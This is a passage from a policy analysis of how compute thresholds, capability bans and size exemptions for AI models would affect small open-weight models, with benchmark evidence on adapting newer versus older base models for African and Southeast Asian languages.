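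Hacking a network or planning an experiment also involves many steps, and one bad mistake can ruin the attempt. A small model that answers exam questions well may lose track of a long task, and it has less room to store specialised facts. For open flagships, the AI Security Institute's estimated delay of four to seven months for hacking is close to Epoch AI's estimate of four months for overall ability. There seems to be no equivalent estimate for small models, so a delay of six to twelve months is best treated as a minimum.

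### Lowering a threshold as training gets cheaper

Regulators who use compute as a sign of danger have good reason to lower their thresholds over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a model with an ability that required compute above a fixed threshold in 2023 may fall below it by 2026.

Epoch AI's estimates show how large the effect can be:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
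|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May update) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scored 20 points higher. Kimi K2.5, released six months after Grok 4, roughly equalled it with about 1/86 of the compute, although the compute figure for Grok 4 is a guess. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, which seems hard to defend if the purpose is to restrict the more capable models.

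These pairs don't give a reliable rate of progress, because companies differ in how efficiently they train models and some may have learned from rivals' models. Researchers who compared language models released from 2012 to 2023 estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

A regulator who lowered a threshold at that rate would multiply it by about 0.35 each year. The formula then needs one more term:

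years = ln(threshold ÷ current compute) ÷ [ln(model's yearly growth) − ln(threshold's yearly growth)]

The logarithm of 0.35 is negative, so subtracting it makes the denominator larger and the wait shorter. If small models' compute doubled each year while the threshold fell at this rate, an 8-billion-parameter model would meet a threshold that started at 10²⁶ after about 2.3 years instead of 5.8, and one that started at 10²⁵ after about a year instead of 2.5.

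Regulators could get the same result by keeping the threshold fixed and adjusting each model's compute for the efficiency of its training. Developers call the adjusted figure effective compute. Qwen3-8B came out about 25 months after GPT-4, and if training efficiency doubled every eight months, it rose nearly ninefold in that time. Qwen3-8B's 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then be equivalent to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 2023 efficiency, three-quarters of the compute used to train GPT-4. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at 2023 efficiency would already cover it.

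The adjustment is probably not far wrong about general ability, even for a model that runs on a laptop. DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B scored 61% on GPQA, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31%. But a model as capable as GPT-4 is not necessarily dangerous. Anyone who adjusts a threshold for efficiency should also ask whether the original threshold was in the right place. More than three years of experience with GPT-4 suggest that a threshold near its level would have been too low for restricting publication.

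No government seems to have lowered an AI compute threshold yet, but some have procedures for changing one. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary to keep up with technological advances, such as better algorithms. California's technology department must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate that September, would make changes harder. According to Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to bills, the Energy Secretary could propose replacing the bill's 10²⁶ definition, but Congress would have to approve the new one.

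Requiring a legislature to approve any change to a threshold protects small models from a sudden change. It also makes it harder to fix a threshold that has become too strict, because legislatures are slow and rarely revisit old definitions. How well the procedure serves small developers therefore depends on the threshold lawmakers first choose.

### Bans that list forbidden traits

Lawmakers can define a forbidden system by what it can do, without setting a numerical threshold. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took this approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Advanced systems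 would then need approval before deployment. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

The definition of superintelligence is broader than the name suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities equal to or above human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It also includes systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Small models are nowhere near capable of that, but whether they match human performance depends on which people and tasks a court uses for comparison. An 8-billion-parameter model can already answer harder science questions than most adults and translate between more languages than almost anyone.

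A further ban concerns what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines these as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six of them. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that had even one. Reason names research automation and hacking among them, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives three more. All five are at least arguable for a small open model:

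| Listed trait | Would a small general-purpose model have it? |
|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly speed up AI research | It can write training code and synthetic data, but probably not speed up frontier research much |
| Can get around restrictions to hack computers | It can help with well-known flaws, but much less with well-defended systems |
| Can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | It probably adds little to what a textbook offers |
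| Can deceive humans | Yes in the everyday sense, because it can write a convincing lie |
| Can modify its own functions | Possibly, if the user gives it tools and access to its own files |

Deception is the biggest problem because almost any chatbot can produce a persuasive false statement, even if no one trained it to. A court might read the trait more narrowly, since the bill is about characteristics that could lead to superintelligence, and it is unlikely to think a Swahili chatbot on a phone could do that. But a cautious company would not want to rely on that reading, especially since the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

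Reason, a libertarian magazine that generally opposes such regulation, criticizes the bill mainly on behalf of the leading labs. It points out that the sponsors' press release described current models as able to hack computers and automate research, both of which are on the list. That is a fair reading of the bill, but it may not trouble the sponsors, who want to stop work on the most advanced systems. They would find a ban on small models harder to defend, because Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs.

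The US ban could affect teams in developing countries through their suppliers. Google might stop publishing new Gemma models, and Hugging Face might remove old ones, because the bill covers possession as well as development. Even MIRI's draft treaty would not restrict existing models.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in the current Congress, which ends in January 2027. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. This would threaten local models much less if its drafters defined the term well. According to Reason, the September bill used the term once, without defining it.

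More precise definitions would solve much of the problem. *Why outcome-based AGI bans’ proposals don’t work*, an essay by a lawyer, argues that a ban must define precursor abilities as precisely as nuclear treaties define fissile material, or policymakers will fall back on compute caps and companies' lawyers will find ways around them. A drafter could, for example, replace "can deceive humans" with a named test, a pass mark and a list of the tools the model may use. Most small models would then clearly fall outside the ban, at least until one reached the pass mark.

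### Rules that let thresholds rise

Thresholds can also rise over time, which keeps small models below them for longer. The simplest way to do this is to tie the threshold to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If a 10²⁵ threshold rose by 50% a year while small models' compute doubled each year, an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 6 years to reach it, compared with 2.5 years for a fixed threshold. If the threshold rose as fast as small models' compute, small models would never reach it.

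A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon can still do so after a more capable model comes out, but a threshold tied to the frontier would eventually permit its release. Such a threshold suits a law meant to monitor the leading companies better than one meant to keep a particular ability out of public hands.

Comparing a new model with the best public one has a similar effect but a better justification. The AI Diffusion Rule would have worked this way, and OpenAI voluntarily used something like it before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to do harmful things, tested it, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models people could already use. The paper calls this a moving target. Each company can justify its release by pointing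 to the last one, even if that model's developer published no comparable tests, and a series of small steps can add up to a large increase in risk.

Small models should still pass this comparison easily, so requiring full tests for each one would be wasteful. Alibaba's Qwen 3 family alone contains 66 models, according to Lambert and Brand.

An exemption by size would be simpler still. If a law exempted every model with fewer than 10 billion total parameters, developers would know before training began whether their model was exempt. The exemption would protect some widely used models. Lambert and Brand found that six Qwen 3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Mistral and Nvidia. But it would not protect either of the original Sunflower models, which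 have 14 and 32 billion parameters. An exemption up to 40 billion would cover them, along with nearly every model that fits on a gaming graphics card.

Drafters could also define covered models broadly and offer a quick exemption for clearly harmless ones. This would handle surprises better than a fixed size limit, but small developers would need to know about the procedure and trust officials to apply it. A team in Kampala might well choose a base model that needed no exemption.

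Governments sometimes loosen their limits. American export controls on computers are the best precedent, because they set a fixed performance threshold and ordinary products caught up with it. By 1999, Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was powerful enough to count as a supercomputer under the rules, which Apple mentioned in its advertising. The government raised the threshold soon afterwards, and several more times over the next few years. Manufacturers had been pressing for the change because they were losing sales.

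Recent AI rules have mostly become looser too. Before its RAISE Act took effect, New York dropped the part that covered distilled models, and the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. Large American companies strongly opposed both limits. A threshold that mainly hurt Ugandan or Indonesian developers would have less powerful opponents, unless companies like Google and Alibaba also wanted it changed.

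### Small models that fail a danger test

The hardest case is a small model that can do something dangerous. Suppose careful testers confirm that a future 8-billion-parameter model can break into hospital networks without help, and the same model is the best available base for dozens of African languages. A size exemption would let its developer release its weights.

The argument against publishing the small model is that the purpose of restricting models is to prevent harm, and a model's small size doesn't reduce the harm it can do. Small size makes matters worse in some ways, because a criminal could run this model on a single gaming card, or run hundreds of copies on rented machines, while running a flagship privately takes a cluster of expensive GPUs. Under a size exemption, developers could also use distillation to fit as much ability as possible into a model just small enough to escape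 scrutiny. On this view, the law should treat the model as it would a flagship with the same test result.

People who would exempt the model can reply that limiting it would improve security little, if at all, and would certainly harm its users. Larger open models would usually have acquired the same skill months earlier, so attackers would already have it. Local teams would lose a base model that they could not easily replace, and clinics and schools without reliable internet could not switch to a hosted version.

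This reply assumes that the limit on larger models has failed. If governments had kept every dangerous flagship private, the small model might be the first one with the skill that anyone could download. Its release would then do as much damage as the limit was designed to prevent. An exemption therefore makes more sense where stronger models are already public than where the limit has kept them private.

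A fixed exemption for small models therefore seems too generous. The law could instead presume that a model below a certain size is safe to publish unless testers show that it has a specified dangerous ability and that no public model already offers the same help. Officials would have to produce this evidence, so local developers would not have to pay for tests. Officials would also have to act before publication, which means checking the few small models from major developers that perform unusually well.

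A developer whose model failed could try to remove the dangerous skill while keeping the model's language skills. Özcan and colleagues discuss machine unlearning methods, which are meant to erase risky knowledge from a model, but note criticism that they can damage useful abilities or are too easy to get around. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better for biology than for hacking, because the ability to find flaws in software is hard to separate from ordinary programming skill. For a team that needs Luganda translation and health advice, a version that was poor at programming would still be far better than no new model.

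## What new base models add for local languages and tasks

If companies stopped publishing new small base models, either because a limit covered them or because publishing was no longer profitable, teams could keep using and adapting the weights they already have, but they would miss later improvements. In the best-controlled experiment on African languages, moving to a base model about a year newer raised the adapted model's average score by only about 2 points out of 100. Without adaptation, the gain was 14.5 points, so people who use models without adapting them would miss much more.

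### The same training data on different bases

*AfriqueLLM* trained every base model on the same mixture of data for 20 African languages, so its results separate the effect of the base model from that of the data. The mixture also included English, French, Portuguese and Arabic to stop the models forgetting those languages. Each model was tested on seven tasks from *AfroBench* (2023), a benchmark that covers 64 African languages.

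| Base model | Released | Parameters (billions) | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8 | 35.3 | 49.4 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 4 | 40.3 | 47.9 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 12 | 54.8 | 58.8 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 | April 2025 | 4 | 31.5 | 54.9 | 23.4 |
| Qwen 3 | April 2025 | 8 | 33.5 | 59.1 | 25.6 |
| Qwen 3 | April 2025 | 14 | 40.3 | 63.6 | 23.3 |
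| Qwen 3.5 | 2026 | 4 | 46.0 | 57.1 | 11.1 |

The two Qwen models with 4 billion parameters offer the fairest comparison between generations because they share a developer and a size. Before adaptation, the newer model was 14.5 points ahead. After both were trained on the same African text, its lead shrank to 2.2 points, so the training gave the older model most of the newer one's advantage.

The choice of developer can matter more than the age of the model. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 came out within weeks of each other, but after adaptation the 4-billion-parameter Qwen scored 7 points higher. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen beat Llama 3.1 8B by almost 10 points after adaptation, and some of that lead is probably due to Alibaba's methods rather than the nine months between the two releases. If a team's usual developer stopped releasing weights, the team might therefore gain more from trying other existing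 base models than it would have from that developer's next version. Scores before adaptation would be a poor guide to which model to choose, since Qwen 3 8B initially scored below Llama.

The 2.2-point average also hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Qwen 3 4B, adapted | Qwen 3.5 4B, adapted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 65.3 | 75.5 | +10.1 |
| Sorting texts by topic | 74.8 | 79.7 | +4.9 |
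| Translation | 59.8 | 63.6 | +3.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 63.6 | 66.0 | +2.4 |
| General knowledge | 43.0 | 43.7 | +0.6 |
| Mathematics | 33.1 | 30.5 | −2.6 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 44.9 | 41.1 | −3.8 |

The newer base model did worse on two of the seven tasks. The team more than made up the loss in mathematics by putting five times as much code and mathematics in the training mixture, which also raised the overall average by 1.2 points.

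Adding local text helped far more with languages that the first training mixture had left out. The team added about 300 million tokens in 30 more African languages and repeated them five times in training. The benchmark covers five of these languages (Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof), and their average score rose by 16.6 points, from 32.0 to 48.6. Scores for the original 20 languages did not fall. Without the added text, adapting the model to those 20 languages had not helped the other five. The five had more room to improve, so their gain is not directly comparable with the 2.2-point gain from a newer base model, but a team working on Luganda would want to add the text before switching to a newer base.

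*Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an older experiment. Llama 3 and 3.1 were harder to improve through continued pretraining than Llama 2, especially in languages with plenty of text. In low-resource languages, the newer models still had more room to improve.

### What the SEA-LION releases add

The successive SEA-LION models are a less reliable test, because AI Singapore changed the training data along with the base. For version 4, it trained the Gemma model on 11 languages and the Qwen model on 7, according to *OpenSeal* (2026). Version 3 used two bases, both from the summer of 2024. *SEA-LION* (2025) reports an average score of 69.35 for the Gemma model and 61.84 for the Llama model. Here too, bases of the same age gave quite different results, though any difference in training data could also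 explain the gap.

AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) is more useful because it includes two generations of Nvidia's Nemotron at the same size. Its scores come from an updated version of *SEA-HELM* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages on which random guessing scores about zero.

| Language | Nemotron 3, 30B | Nemotron 3.5, 30B | SEA-LION v4.8, 30B | Nemotron 3, 120B | SEA-LION v4.8, 120B |
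|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 22.5 | 17.2 | 33.1 | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Filipino | 55.5 | 58.7 | 61.8 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Malay | 58.0 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Vietnamese | 60.7 | 61.0 | 64.9 | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 62.9 | 58.7 | 62.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 | 64.3 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Average | 46.9 | 46.1 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 63.4 |

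The newer Nemotron was slightly worse on average and 5 points worse in Tamil. Developers of general-purpose models mostly aim at English, code and reasoning, so a new release may not be better in Tamil or Thai. Regional training raised the average by 4.7 points for the smaller model, which had 150 billion tokens of continued pretraining, and by 14.1 points for the larger model, which had only 33.5 billion.

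Tamil is the only South Asian language in these results, and it is an official language of Singapore. So the scores are weak evidence about Hindi, Bengali or Urdu, which have far more speakers and different scripts.

### How far small open models trail large ones

In 2024, open models were a long way behind closed ones in African languages. *IrokoBench* (2024), which tests 17 of them on knowledge, mathematics and inference, put GPT-4o 21.9 points ahead of the best open model, Gemma 2 27B. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares two generations of Gemma with closed models on the short version of AfroBench:

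| Model | English | 14 African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 39.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (closed) | 79.7 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 81.0 | 67.0 |

The mid-sized Gemma models were about as good as the closed ones in English, but in African languages Gemma 2 27B trailed GPT-4.1 by 23.5 points and Gemma 3 27B trailed it by 14.4. Gemma 3 improved most at recognising what users want and at mathematics, but its score for translating into African languages fell from 39.1 to 33.1.

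Newer small models are also catching up with an older, larger one. On *AfriqueLLM*'s set of languages, Gemma 3 4B trailed Gemma 3 27B by 20.4 points, while Qwen 3.5 4B, about a year newer, trailed it by 14.7. Adapting Qwen 3.5 4B with a mix that included the extra code and mathematics cut its gap to 2.4 points.

But large models have improved too, and these figures don't show whether the gap between the newest small and large models is shrinking. The Nemotron results suggest that it can grow. The 30-billion-parameter model trailed the 120-billion-parameter one by 2.4 points before adaptation and by almost 12 afterward.

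### Too little text and too many tokens

Models tend to do worst in the languages with the least text online. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* compared GPT-4o's performance in 14 African languages with the amount of web text available in each. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both measures put the languages in the same order, was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation. The sample is small, but the amounts of text differ greatly. *AfriqueLLM* found about 2.9 billion tokens in Swahili, 42 million in Luganda and 18 million in Wolof.

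Tokenizers cause a separate problem. A developer usually builds a tokenizer by giving the most frequent sequences of characters in a large text sample, such as common English words, their own tokens. If the sample contained little text in some other script, the tokenizer splits words in that script into short pieces, sometimes down to single bytes. The Amharic greeting ሰላም has three characters, which computers normally store as three bytes each, so at worst it takes nine tokens, while "hello" usually takes one.

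In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured this on translations of the same sentences. The figures below are for the tokenizer that GPT-5 shares with OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. The last two columns apply them to a 1,000-word health leaflet and to a model that can read 8,000 tokens at once.

| Language | Tokens per word | Tokens in the leaflet | Words that fit in 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
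| English | 1.22 | 1,220 | 6,557 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 2,260 | 3,540 |
| Luganda | 2.52 | 2,520 | 3,175 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 8,970 | 892 |

The Amharic leaflet would not fit in the available space, although the English one would take up less than a sixth of it. The model would also need over seven times as many steps to write the Amharic version, which is slow on a laptop and expensive through an API. The true difference is probably somewhat smaller, because a translated leaflet would have fewer words, since one Amharic word often means as much as several English ones.

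A new base model can help a lot here. With Gemma 4's tokenizer, the same Amharic leaflet would take about 3,000 tokens. But newer tokenizers don't help every language. Text in N'Ko, a script used for Bambara and related West African languages, needs almost nine times as many tokens as English with both GPT-5's tokenizer and Gemma 4's.

Local teams find it hard to fix a bad tokenizer themselves. Nemotron's tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer. AI Singapore kept it because replacing it would have meant changing the parts of the network that read and produce tokens. AI Singapore suspects the tokenizer is one reason Tamil and Burmese still lag despite a lot of extra training.

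Token counts cannot explain every weak result. Gemini 2.0 sorted Zulu texts by topic almost as well as English ones but did much worse with Wolof texts, even though Wolof takes fewer tokens per word than Zulu. A shortage of Wolof text is a more likely cause.

### Work that an old base can still do

Translation is the clearest case where an old model is good enough. Meta released NLLB, which only translates, in 2022. In *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM*, Gritta, Lambert and colleagues (2026) compared it with much newer models on 19 African languages. On one test set, the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB scored 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters scored 0.572. They then fine-tuned a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, mostly on NLLB's translations, and it scored 0.622, so the new base barely improved on NLLB's score but needed only about a quarter of the parameters.

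Teams can also keep improving older translation models. In *AfriNLLB*, Moslem, Wassie and Abebe (2026) fine-tuned the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB on a single GPU, removed four of its twelve decoder layers (which generate the translation) and trained it again. The smaller model translated from English slightly better than the original and, with its weights stored at lower precision, took less than half the time.

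Older and newer base models also did about equally well at understanding and writing Wolof, which 23 million people speak, mostly in Senegal. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen 3 for the telecoms company Orange and compared the result with Oolel, another group's Wolof model built on the older Qwen 2.5. On their scale, random answers score 0 and the maximum is 1.

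| Skill | Oolel, 7B (Qwen 2.5) | Orange's model, 8B (Qwen 3) | Qwen 3 8B, unadapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding Wolof | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Writing Wolof | 0.31 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| Answering questions from long documents | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Following detailed instructions | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Using software tools | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

The Qwen 2.5 model would be good enough for sorting customers' messages or answering simple questions from a company's documents. It would be useless for an assistant that has to look up a bill or book an appointment, because that requires calling other software. The older base may be only part of the reason, since Oolel's training may also have weakened its tool use. Orange's training reduced Qwen 3's tool score from 0.67 to 0.46, mainly because the adapted model called tools when none were needed.

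Evidence on long documents is mixed. Oolel matched Orange's model, but the two tests had only 159 questions in total. *AfriqueLLM* tested translation of health texts in blocks of ten sentences, which is short for a test of long documents. The adapted Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.5 when translating into African languages, close to the adapted Qwen 3 14B (59.2) and Gemma 3 12B (60.2). It scored 57.3 when translating into English, while the other two scored above 73. Those two models are larger as well as newer, so the gap can't be attributed to the age of the base model alone.

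A new base model can add speech or image abilities that the old one lacks entirely. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B accept only text, and training them on more written Luganda will not enable them to process speech, as Gemma 4 can. A team could put a separate speech recogniser in front of an old model, but two models take more memory than one, and the recogniser passes its mistakes on to the old model.

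### Results outside the laboratory

No health, farming or education service seems to have published a trial in which it changed only the base model. Ghanaian pupils' gains with the Rori tutor suggest that a simple service can work, but they do not show how much a newer model would improve it.

Orange's work comes closest. Twelve Wolof speakers compared answers from five models without knowing which model had written which. They covered nine tasks, including customer questions, summaries and translation. From their choices, Lecorvé and colleagues estimated each model's chance of winning a comparison:

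| Model | Overall | Quality of the Wolof |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 67% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 64% | 60% |
| Orange's model, 8B | 57% | 59% |
| Oolel, 7B | 48% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B, unadapted | 14% | 16% |

Adaptation made far more difference than using a newer base model. Orange's model and Oolel were also trained on different data, so the newer base explains at most part of the gap between them. The annotators work for Orange, which is now piloting its models in customer care for a service with several million potential users. Orange has not published the pilot results, which would be better evidence of whether customers get their problems solved.

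### Whether data or the base is the tighter limit

Orange's experience supports the view that local teams need text and computing more than new base models, since a newer Qwen would not have given its researchers more of either. Lecorvé and colleagues could collect only 13 million tokens of raw Wolof, which proved too little for continued pretraining. They relied instead on instructions and conversations translated into Wolof with Google Translate, along with pairs of French and Wolof sentences. They had one or two GPUs for each training run, too few to repeat runs and check how much the results varied by chance.

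Better data can also reduce the computing a team needs. Gritta and colleagues trained one model on 44.9 billion tokens of unfiltered translations and another on the best 1.8 billion, and the two scored about the same. They also found that 60 million tokens of careful human translation worked about as well as 535 million tokens from a larger curated collection. A funder with a fixed budget may therefore do more good by paying translators than by paying for a bigger training run.

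The best reply is that a better base reduces the amount of local work needed. An earlier project, Lugha-Llama, adapted Llama 3.1 8B with African text and scored 45.9 on *AfriqueLLM*'s tests. Qwen 3.5 4B, which is half the size, scored 46.0 without adaptation. A clinic or school with no AI team could download the newer model and get a similar result. These users would lose more than well-organised teams like Sunbird's if new small models stopped arriving.

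But that benefit depends on how much text the base's developer could find. In Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof, the unadapted Qwen 3.5 4B averaged only 32.3, and it needed text in those languages to improve. New bases can replace a good deal of local work in Swahili or Hausa. In Luganda and Wolof, a lack of text still limits models more than the base does. Beyond what local data can provide, a new base mainly offers those languages a better tokenizer or a new ability such as speech.

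The cost of computing is a fairly small obstacle for a funded team. *AfriqueLLM* reports that adapting Qwen 3 8B to the original 20 languages took 18.3 hours on 64 H100 GPUs, or about 1,170 GPU-hours. At $3 to $12 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $3,500 to $14,000, not counting failed runs and salaries. A university could find that much every year or two to move to a new base model, but most of the data scientists on Zindi could not.

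### The cost of ageing weights

A team that adapts its own models would probably score a few points lower for each generation of base models it missed. In the two controlled comparisons, the newer base model scored 2.2 points higher on African languages after adaptation and 0.8 points lower on Southeast Asian languages without it. If a gain of 2 points a year were typical, going three years without new base models would lower the team's scores by about 6 points, roughly half of what adaptation added to Qwen 3.5 4B. This estimate is a guess from very little evidence, and missing a single release with much better African or Asian training data could make the loss much larger.

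Benchmarks also don't measure all the harm of relying on an older base model. A model's training data has an end date, so a health assistant built in 2029 on a 2026 base would lack information about a malaria treatment introduced in between. The team could supply the new guidelines as documents or fine-tune the model on them, but it would first have to notice what had changed. People with a good connection could keep using hosted models that improved every few months, while the clinics and schools that chose small models because they have no reliable internet would fall further behind each year.
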